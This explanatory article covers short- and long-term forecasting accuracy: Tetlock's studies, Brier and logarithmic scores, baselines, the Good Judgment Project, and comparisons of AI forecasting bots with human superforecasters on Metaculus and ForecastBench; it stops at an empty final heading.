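# Short-term and long-term forecasting: how far ahead events can be predicted, and what this means for AI

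## What does it mean to forecast well, and what exactly is being claimed about the long term?

Forecasting means stating in advance what will happen or how likely it is. Weather services, central banks, intelligence agencies and bookmakers all do it. Since the 1980s, researchers have also run experiments in which people estimate the probabilities of events involving wars, elections and economies, and have checked the estimates against what happened. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date its outcome becomes known. Short-term here means a horizon of up to about one year, medium-term one to ten years, and long-term ten years or more. Forecasts about artificial intelligence cover all of these horizons, from next spring's test scores to whether machines will match people at most cognitive work by mid-century. Governments and companies have to decide how much to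 trust the long-term ones.

A common claim is that long-term forecasting is impossible. In its strong form, the claim is that skilled forecasters beat guesswork over weeks and months, but nobody can foresee anything years ahead except what is already obvious. The best-known statement of this view comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments supply much of the evidence for short-term skill. In 2015, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that, lucky hits aside, nobody had shown an ability to forecast world politics or the economy a decade ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Tetlock added that in his own research, expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

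A review of long-range forecasting by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found weaker support for that last remark than its fame suggests. Accuracy fell toward chance without reaching it, and it fell by less than the reviewer had assumed on first hearing the claim. The forecasts that Tetlock's 2005 book called "long-term" also mostly had horizons of three to five years, since only a few ten-year forecasts had come due, so most of them are medium-term by the definitions above.

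The weaker claim is that accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, at a rate that depends on the subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, present this as the more nuanced view. It is hard to dispute, since astronomers can work with regularities that last billions of years, while small errors in the starting data ruin a weather simulation within weeks. People still disagree about whether forecasters can show skill a decade ahead on any subject that people care about and that isn't already obvious.

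Tetlock uses the term "skeptics" for people who think it is futile to try to forecast. *Why prediction is pointless* (Collins, 2016) quotes passages from Tetlock's 2005 book that describe two kinds of skeptic. Some blame the nature of the world, where small accidents can change the course of history. Others blame the human mind, which sees patterns in noise and dislikes ambiguity. Skeptics attribute a forecaster's good long-range record to luck.

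Meliorists also expect forecasts to fail often, but they think many systems correct themselves after a disturbance, which leaves pockets of predictability. In their view, how long a pocket lasts depends on the period, the outcome and the forecaster. Tetlock and colleagues complain that neither camp has said what result would change its mind, and they would like each to commit to a number beforehand. For example, a skeptic might bet that experts' advantage over non-experts is zero beyond five years, while a meliorist might bet that it is small but positive. Settling the bet requires a way to measure accuracy.

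### Probabilities, and why one outcome proves so little

A probability forecast says how likely an event is, and describes the event precisely enough that anyone can later check whether it happened. An example is a 70% chance that a certain government falls before 1 July. If the government survives, the forecaster was not necessarily wrong, because the forecast gave survival a 30% chance, and a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

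We can't observe an event's true probability, only whether the event happened. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022. The true annual risk may have been 5%, and the world got lucky, or it may have been a billion times smaller, but the record of those years is the same either way. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulations. They asked AI models to forecast events in two computer games and a simulated epidemic, then replayed each world up to 1,000 times from the same saved moment. If a disaster struck a city in 15 of 1,000 replays, its probability was about 1.5%, and they could compare a model's forecast with that figure. Real history runs only once, so for real events we have to collect many forecasts and score them together.

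### The Brier score and its parts

The usual score is the work of Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Take the probability given, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. A forecast of 90% earns (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, also counted the gap for the event's not happening, which doubles every figure, and some papers still follow him.)

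Brier's worry was that forecasters would play the system, shading their forecasts to suit the scoring. Squaring removes the temptation. If the event's probability is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

The last term is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so a forecaster's best policy is to state what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. No forecaster can reduce the other term, *p*(1 − *p*). Even someone who knows that a coin is fair scores 0.25 on it. A bad average score may therefore be due to poor forecasting or just to hard questions.

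To tell these apart, group the forecasts by the probability given. Suppose a forecaster gives ten governments a chance of falling within the year:

| Probability given | Number of forecasts | Governments that fell | Share that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |

Scored one by one, these ten forecasts average 0.22. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sets out the standard way of splitting that figure, which in the terms used here is

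$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar x_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar x_k-\bar x)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar x(1-\bar x)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where *N* is the number of forecasts, *n*ₖ the number in group *k*, *f*ₖ the probability given to that group, x̄ₖ the share of its events that happened, and x̄ the share that happened overall.

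Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The 20% group is exactly right and the 80% group is 20 points too high, so the calibration error is half of 0.2², or 0.02. Discrimination, which many papers call "resolution", is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Four governments in ten fell, so the base rate is 40%. The share that fell in each group is 20 points from that rate, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Subtracting discrimination from the sum of the other two gives 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

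A forecaster who answered 40% to all ten questions would have perfect calibration, no discrimination and a score of 0.24. The overconfident forecaster did slightly better, and would have scored 0.20 by saying 60% instead of 80%. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that forecasters with good discrimination can get a good Brier score despite being overconfident, and that anyone weighing a probability against costs needs the probability itself to be right.

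Calibration alone misleads in the other direction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between them. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else is worse calibrated but far more informative. The Brier score correctly favours the second forecast, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better), but the gap looks tiny because nearly all 100 questions have the easy answer "no".

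It also takes many questions to establish a small difference in skill between forecasters. MacKay considers a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every question, competing against an imaginary rival who knows the true probabilities, which are all near 50%. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of scoring better over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. These figures hold only if the questions are independent, and Paleka and colleagues point out that one election or pandemic can drive the answers to many questions at once. Both problems are worse for long-term forecasts, because few have settled and those few cover the same period of history.

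### The logarithmic score

The main alternative looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually occurred, and takes its negative natural logarithm. Zero is again perfect. The two scores part company when a forecaster is confident and wrong. For an event that does not happen:

| Probability given | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
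| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Raising a forecast from 90% to 99.9% cuts the probability of the other outcome from 10% to 0.1%. If that other outcome happens, the change raises the Brier score by less than a quarter but triples the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty is infinite for a forecaster who gave 0% to what happened. MacKay defends even this as apt in some settings, because a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt. In practice researchers limit the penalty. Tetlock and colleagues, whose forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% before taking logarithms.

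The choice of scoring rule matters a lot for rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of one is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. This tenfold underestimate worsens the expected Brier score by less than 1%, but the expected logarithmic score by about 25%. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend the logarithmic score when the aim is to stop forecasters from overlooking catastrophes. A good average Brier score on everyday questions is weak evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

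### Baselines, or the forecaster to beat

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would strike districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were correct. After Finley published the results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, traces much of the science of checking forecasts to the argument that followed.

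Gilbert did not conclude that Finley's forecasts were useless. Finley's 100 tornado forecasts caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, whereas 100 random alarms would have caught about two. He could plainly tell when a tornado was more likely. Yet he had a lower percentage of correct forecasts than he would have had by never forecasting a tornado, because that measure counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equal errors.

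A baseline is a simple rule that a forecaster must beat to show skill, such as predicting no change, the base rate, or the continuation of a trend. These rules require no insight, yet they can score very well. If an event happens in 2% of cases, always answering 0% earns a Brier score of 0.02, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A low score may reflect only how rare the event was, so researchers often report a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of the base rate. For the ten governments it is 1 − 0.22/0.24, or about 8%. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, (discrimination − calibration error) / uncertainty. MacKay cautions that even skill scores don't allow a fair comparison between sets of questions with different base rates.

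Baselines matter even more when comparing forecasts over different horizons. An event with a constant 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. A forecaster who gives the correct base rate, and so shows no skill beyond it, has an expected Brier score of 0.01 on the one-year question and 0.17 on the 25-year question. Lower scores are better, so a raw comparison would make the forecaster look less skilled at longer range, when the scores differ only because the 25-year outcome is more uncertain.

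Nobody knows in advance how often events will happen during the period they are forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues calculated their base rates afterwards and acknowledged that this gave the baseline an unfair advantage. Lee and colleagues avoided hindsight by taking base rates from other runs of the simulation, and these were still hard to beat. In FreeCiv, a game of competing civilisations, none of 24 AI models beat the base rate on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. The best model's average squared error against those probabilities was 0.103, compared with 0.074 for the base rate.

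### Three meanings of "impossible"

People who call long-term forecasting impossible may mean that it is no better than chance. On yes-or-no questions, this would mean that forecasters cannot beat someone who always answers 50%, or someone who flips a coin, whom researchers often call a dart-throwing chimp. This is the strongest version of the claim and the easiest to refute. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody needed to be a geopolitical genius in the 1990s to see that Pakistan and North Korea were more likely to become nuclear powers than Ireland or Iceland.

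People who say long-term forecasting fails may mean that it is no better than a baseline. This is the fairest reading of Tetlock's "excruciatingly obvious", since a base rate or a continuing trend expresses the obvious prediction. The claim is about forecasters' skill more than about how predictable the future is. If populations or borders change slowly, "much the same as now" can be an accurate forecast for decades, and an expert who fails to improve on it has shown no skill even though the subject was quite predictable.

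Or they may mean that long-term forecasts are too vague to help anyone decide anything. Some are vaguely worded. Open Philanthropy's examples include a 1964 forecast that automation would have reached "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which nobody can mark right or wrong without first deciding what such a machine is. Others are clearly worded, but their probabilities are too uncertain to act on. How much uncertainty is too much depends on the decision. A precaution that would prevent a loss is worth buying when the probability of the loss exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss. If that ratio is 1%, a forecast that puts the risk somewhere between 5% and 30% is enough to justify the precaution, but if the ratio is 15%, the same forecast doesn't settle whether to buy it.

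A forecast's accuracy can thus differ from its usefulness. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguishes quality, which is how well forecasts match events, from value, which is how much they benefit the people who act on them. Finley's tornado forecasts had some quality. But according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen ordered an end to them in 1887 because he believed that predicting tornadoes would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes themselves.

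## How accurate are skilled forecasters over weeks and months?

Much of the evidence that people can forecast world events with skill comes from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored it to learn how to get accurate probabilities from a crowd. Official advice had often left probabilities out. *Value of Precision* recounts that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance".

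Five university-based teams recruited volunteers and gave daily probabilities on the same hundreds of questions, which a control group also answered. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The questions included whether Greece would leave the eurozone and whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. A superforecaster told the research group AI Impacts that the organisers excluded easy questions by choosing ones on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The events were generally between a month and a year away, and Open Philanthropy notes that most forecasts were made one to six months ahead.

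The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. IARPA had asked each team to beat the control group's combined forecast by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth. The project beat that forecast by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then stopped funding the other university teams, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. The project's volunteers were forty on average, and five in six were men. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of them over the first two years, describes them as above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

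Tetlock has also said the project did 25% to 30% better than a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The traders in this one were professional analysts with access to classified information.

AI Impacts takes these percentages to mean reductions in the Brier score. The project used Brier's original scale, on which scores are twice as large as on the scale used here. On our scale, random guessing would have scored about 0.27, and Doug Lorch, the best forecaster of the second year, scored 0.07. Someone who is 93% sure of every answer, and right 93% of the time, would score about the same as Lorch. Someone who is 80% sure and right 80% of the time would score 0.16, which was roughly in the middle of the participants' scores.

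These scores overstate the forecasters' skill in one respect. As *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* explains, the scores are averages over days as well as questions, so they include forecasts from the final days, when the answer was often plain. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied a follow-up tournament that IARPA launched in 2017 and found that average accuracy rose steadily over the last twelve weeks before a question settled. Forecasting gets easier as news accumulates and some outcomes are ruled out, just as fewer baseball teams can still win the World Series after each round of play-offs.

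### Where the accuracy came from

Each year the project picked the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them together in teams for the following year. About 70% of them stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so expected if their success had been pure luck. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65.

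That correlation is high, but not high enough to explain the 70%. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 means that only about a quarter of the top 2% would stay there. Working in elite teams therefore probably made already skilled forecasters better. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) likewise concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

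AI Impacts collected the project's figures for the other sources of accuracy, several of them from Tetlock and Gardner's book:

| Comparison | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasters with an hour's training, against those without | 6% to 11% |
| Forecasters in teams, against individuals | 23% |
| Teams of ordinary forecasters, against the average of a crowd | about 10% |
| Prediction markets, against teams of ordinary forecasters | about 20% |
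| Teams of superforecasters, against prediction markets | 15% to 30% |

The percentages can't be added together, because each row uses a different baseline. The last row also combines the effects of selection and teamwork, since the superforecasters had both.

The project randomly assigned some volunteers to the training module, which covered base rates, averaging several estimates and common biases. Those volunteers did better in all four years. They also revised their forecasts more often, which helps when the score is a daily average, so part of the gain may have come from extra effort. AI Impacts thinks the training had a direct effect as well. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later reanalysis, estimates each forecaster's underlying ability from their choices and interprets both the training and team results differently. Those results are therefore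 less certain than the evidence for lasting differences between people.

The value of frequent updating is harder to measure, because forecasters chose how often to update. Those who updated more were more accurate, as were those who spent longer on each question, but those who answered more questions were not clearly more accurate. Tetlock has written that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does. AI Impacts looked for the data behind this claim, or a definition of the trait, and found neither.

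The project's official forecasts were weighted averages of its volunteers' probabilities, with more weight on people who had good records and updated often. The project then extremized the result, meaning that it pushed the average away from 50%. One common formula is

$$p'=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

where *p* is the crowd's average and *a* is a number greater than 1. With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is that people who each say 70% may have different evidence, and anyone who had all of it would be surer than any of them. But if they have all read the same newspapers, 70% may already be right. In that case moving to 84% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23.

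How much extremizing helped is disputed. One expert told AI Impacts that, on more recent data, its success in the tournament looked like a fluke. AI Impacts adds that extremizing should usually bring small gains but occasionally large losses, a pattern that could easily go unseen in a four-year contest.

Crowds are often well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts from four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically off in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

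### From a base rate to a forecast

Tetlock's method, as AI Impacts summarises it, is to break the question into parts, look up how often such things usually happen, adjust cautiously for the details of the case, and combine the result with other people's views. Poor forecasters skip most of this. *Book Review* (2016), from the blog Slate Star Codex, gives a hypothetical example in which poor forecasters are asked about war between North and South Korea. One thinks North Korea is crazy and puts the chance of war at 90%, while another thinks wars are rare these days and puts it at 10%.

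One real example is the question of whether the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on Friday 10 March 2023. The Fed was due to decide twelve days later. The probabilities below are invented to show the method.

1. Start with the base rate. The Fed had raised rates at each of its last eight meetings. That doesn't justify 100%, since every run ends, so a common rule of thumb adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Nine out of ten gives 90%, or odds of 9 to 1.
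2. Adjust for the news. The rule is to multiply the odds by the probability of the news if the Fed is going to raise rates, divided by its probability if the Fed is not. Suppose a big bank failure is three times as likely before a meeting at which the Fed holds back. The odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%.
3. Try another route. The Fed might hold back if the panic spread to other banks before the meeting. If there is a 20% chance of that, and the old 90% applies otherwise, the probability of a rise is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.
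4. Ask other people, and combine. One teammate may recall that the Fed eased policy after the stock market crash of 1987, which argues for a lower figure. Another may answer that inflation is still far above the Fed's target. If neither argument wins, the forecast stays at about 74%.
5. Keep updating. Each day that passes without a wider panic, or a hint from the Fed that it will stop, is worth a point or two.

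On 22 March the Fed raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point. A forecast of 75% had a Brier score of 0.06. A forecaster who overreacted at the second step, judging the bank failure ten times as likely before a pause as before an increase, would have said 47% and scored 0.28.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, uses the same episode to illustrate their discipline. Its *Not So Fast* says that futures markets swung sharply towards the view that rate rises were over, while the superforecasters "barely budged" because the Fed had given no signal of its own. The superforecasters were right, but Good Judgment chose the example, and people who were slow to notice a real turning point would also have barely changed their forecasts.

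Small differences in a question's wording matter. AI Impacts discusses a question about whether tests would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's body, and warns against answering an easier one instead, such as whether Israel would have been willing to kill him. Precise probabilities also help, at least for the best forecasters. Rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate.

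### The project's results by horizon

The best evidence on forecasts made a year ahead is a chart that Open Philanthropy reproduces from the project's unpublished fourth-year report to IARPA. It plots accuracy on yes-or-no questions from the second to the fourth year against the number of days left before a question closed. About 375 days out, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right.

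The chart's measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of real events that a forecaster catches against the share of non-events that set off a false alarm, as the probability needed to raise an alarm is lowered. If every event that happened is paired with every event that didn't, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the higher probability to the one that happened, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

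In the earlier scoring example, four of the ten governments fell and six survived, which makes 24 pairs of one that fell and one that survived. The government that fell had the higher probability of falling in 12 pairs, the two probabilities were equal in ten, and the government that survived had the higher one in two. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Open Philanthropy loosely describes the AUC as how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%, which was the case for seven of these ten governments.

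AUC measures discrimination, not calibration. If the forecaster had given those governments chances of 1% and 2% instead of 20% and 80%, the AUC would still be 0.71, although the probabilities would have been far too low. The flat stretch between 375 and 125 days therefore shows that superforecasters were about equally good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but their "80%" forecasts may have been more reliable at one distance than at the other. Similarly, an ordinary forecaster whose AUC was near chance at 375 days might still have been well calibrated.

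Another problem is that the longest horizons on the chart must depend on fewer questions, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. Only a question open for more than a year can have a forecast from 375 days before it closed, and most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months.

The book's comparison, like the chart, favors superforecasters. Over all four years, they were more accurate looking 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were looking 100 days ahead. Tetlock later gave the figures as 400 days and about 80, citing another set of curves that AI Impacts found hard to interpret. None of this suggests that skill in forecasting world politics disappears within a few months. Open Philanthropy thinks the results are compatible with a fairly slow decline beyond a year, but the project asked too few long-range questions to tell.

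### AI forecasters catch up

For most of the time since the tournament, the best short-term forecasters were people. Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has tested this by pitting teams of its best human forecasters, called Pros, against bots that use language models to research a question and submit a probability.

Metaculus's own bots follow a simple version of the superforecaster's routine. They search the news, then ask a model how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and what could lead to a yes or a no. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Each bot forecasts five times and combines the answers. The best bots from outside Metaculus do more elaborate research and usually use several models.

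To compare the groups, Metaculus takes the ten bots that did best on one set of questions and tests them as a team on another set, which the professionals also answer. The score for each yes-or-no question is

$$100\times\ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}$$

so a negative average means that the professionals were ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the full series:

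| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that where the professionals gave 70% to what happened, the bots typically gave about 57%. At −0.26, the bots would have given 69.8%. The spring contest had 99 shared questions and a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4, which doesn't rule out a modest lead for the professionals or a small one for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

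AI systems have also risen in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete directly. Each season's cup has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, reports that people took the first two places in the spring and a system from the start-up Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot led the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The summer cup ended in September with AI systems in the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and it was the first cup an AI had won.

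Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, so the change across several contests is better evidence than any one ranking. The results also come mainly from specialised systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's own bot, which used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came 33rd in the spring cup among the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general-purpose models were only about six months behind the specialised ones.

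The claim of parity that drew the most criticism concerns ForecastBench, a benchmark with two kinds of question. Its "dataset" questions are computer-generated from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

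"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker finding than "equally accurate". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so it is quite possible that the superforecasters are more accurate than those systems. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

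Good Judgment's main objection is that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024. The superforecasters answered one set of questions then, mostly working alone and rarely updating their forecasts, and AI systems have since answered different ones. The institute adjusts for question difficulty to compare the two, but accepts that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also complains that many "market" questions are really about data, such as one that asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. A survey respondent in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from early 2026, adds that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance.

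Another objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. The institute had found earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Fed's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market at a little over 90% and the AI system at one point below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but forecasting 100% rather than 92% on one question improves the Brier score by less than 0.01.

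The human forecasts on ForecastBench are old, which is a good reason to distrust its exact ranking. Metaculus doesn't have this problem, because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. They can also discuss the questions, and their forecasts are hidden from the bots. In its article criticizing ForecastBench, Good Judgment says Metaculus's professionals beat AI "by a large margin" in every contest. They did so in most contests up to mid-2025, but the two in 2026 were close to a tie.

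Good Judgment still has some evidence that its own forecasters can beat a market. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares their forecasts for 16 US Senate elections with prices on the prediction market Polymarket, both taken the day before the vote. The superforecasters had the better average Brier score, 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. In Kansas, they moved from 52% to 55% for the winning Democrat over the last week, while Polymarket jumped from 38% to 53%. However, they also gave the winning Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan higher chances than Polymarket did. When one party does well nationally, a single correct judgment about the national mood could produce most of that lead.

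The Senate comparison and the Metaculus contests provide little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The Senate forecasts were made one day ahead. Metaculus's spring questions opened between January and mid-April and settled by the end of May, and each bot had an hour and a half to answer and could not update its answer afterwards. ForecastBench ranks a new system 50 days after it submits its forecasts, with a preliminary ranking after about ten. Good Judgment pointed out in early 2026 that the benchmark's longer-range questions had not yet settled. The evidence that AI systems match the best human forecasters therefore comes mostly from forecasts made days to a few months ahead, which is shorter than the 375 days at which the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters were still well above chance.

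## How fast does accuracy fall as the forecast horizon grows?

The claim that accuracy falls to about chance after five years comes from research that Tetlock published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. For almost twenty years, he asked some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists to predict political and economic events. They made about 28,000 predictions, according to an essay by Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Other accounts give 82,361, about three times as many, probably because a typical question asked for three probabilities.

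Tetlock asked experts to rate each possible outcome of a question from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. According to Open Philanthropy, Tetlock asked each expert an average of seventeen such questions per country about four countries, two inside their specialism and two outside.

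In this study, chance means giving each of the three answers a probability of one in three. The average expert did slightly better than chance and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best, and Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. Collins, drawing on the economist Bryan Caplan, adds that chance was hard to beat because all three answers were plausible. If one of them had been growth of a million per cent, the experts would have given it a probability near zero and beaten chance easily, without knowing any more about the economy.

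Style of thinking best separated good forecasters from bad ones. Tetlock called forecasters "hedgehogs" if they explained everything with one big idea, and "foxes" if they drew on many sources and readily changed their minds. Foxes beat chance and sometimes beat extrapolation, while hedgehogs did worse than chance. Some hedgehogs objected that the questions didn't look far enough ahead, since the great trends they believed in would show only in the long run. Collins answers that hedgehogs came from all over the political spectrum and believed in different trends, so only a few of them could be right.

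### The five-year claim

In their 2011 essay, Gardner and Tetlock wrote that the average expert's forecasts, including those for the next year or two, were only slightly more accurate overall than random guessing. A year later, Tetlock and Mike Horowitz made much the same claim about five-year forecasts, writing in *Foreign Policy* that most experts do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps" (quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*, 2012). They invited readers to imagine how much harder it must be to look 15 or 20 years ahead.

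The claim that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" dates from 2015. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that hardly anyone can do appreciably better than random guessing five years ahead, and that those who do still don't beat simple extrapolation.

Experts who barely beat chance at five years may do no better at shorter horizons, so we have to compare their shorter forecasts with their longer ones to see whether accuracy declines. Open Philanthropy took the scores from Tetlock's book, where "short-term" means one to two years and "long-term" mostly means three to five. The "non-experts" are specialists forecasting outside their own field.

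| Forecasts | Calibration error | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Discrimination | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

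The two columns in everyday units use Tetlock's conversion. A calibration error of 0.01 is an average gap of about ten percentage points, and an error of 0.04 is a gap of about twenty. Each 0.01 of discrimination means the forecasts captured about 6% of the variation in outcomes.

Forecasts no better than chance would score zero on discrimination. The experts' discrimination score fell by about a fifth from the shorter horizon to the longer one, and their calibration got worse by about one percentage point. The non-experts' discrimination fell by less than a tenth, and their calibration improved. These results are why Open Philanthropy doubts the famous line.

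The line still has some basis. A forecaster who gives every answer one chance in three scores about zero on discrimination minus calibration error. The experts scored +0.004 on their short-term forecasts, just above chance, and −0.005 on their long-term ones, just below it.

The forecasters had little accuracy to lose, and they lost it because their calibration got worse. Their long-term forecasts still distinguished likely outcomes from unlikely ones nearly as well as their short-term forecasts did. Forecasters can improve calibration without learning anything more about the future.

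Even this modest drop may not be due to the longer horizon alone, because Tetlock did not ask about every subject at the same horizons. He asked about tax rates, inflation and unemployment two or five years ahead, about defence spending, conscription and alliances five or ten years ahead, and about national borders ten or twenty-five years ahead. The long-term questions therefore covered some subjects that the short-term questions did not, and those subjects may have been easier or harder to forecast.

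Tetlock has since withdrawn the strong reading of his 2005 study. In a 2023 paper, he and his colleagues write that the study "did not however show the futility of forecasting beyond 3 or 5 years" and had no data directly on the question. They say that accuracy did fall as the forecast horizon grew, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the kind of event. They also complain that reviewers keen to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

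### What forecasting websites show

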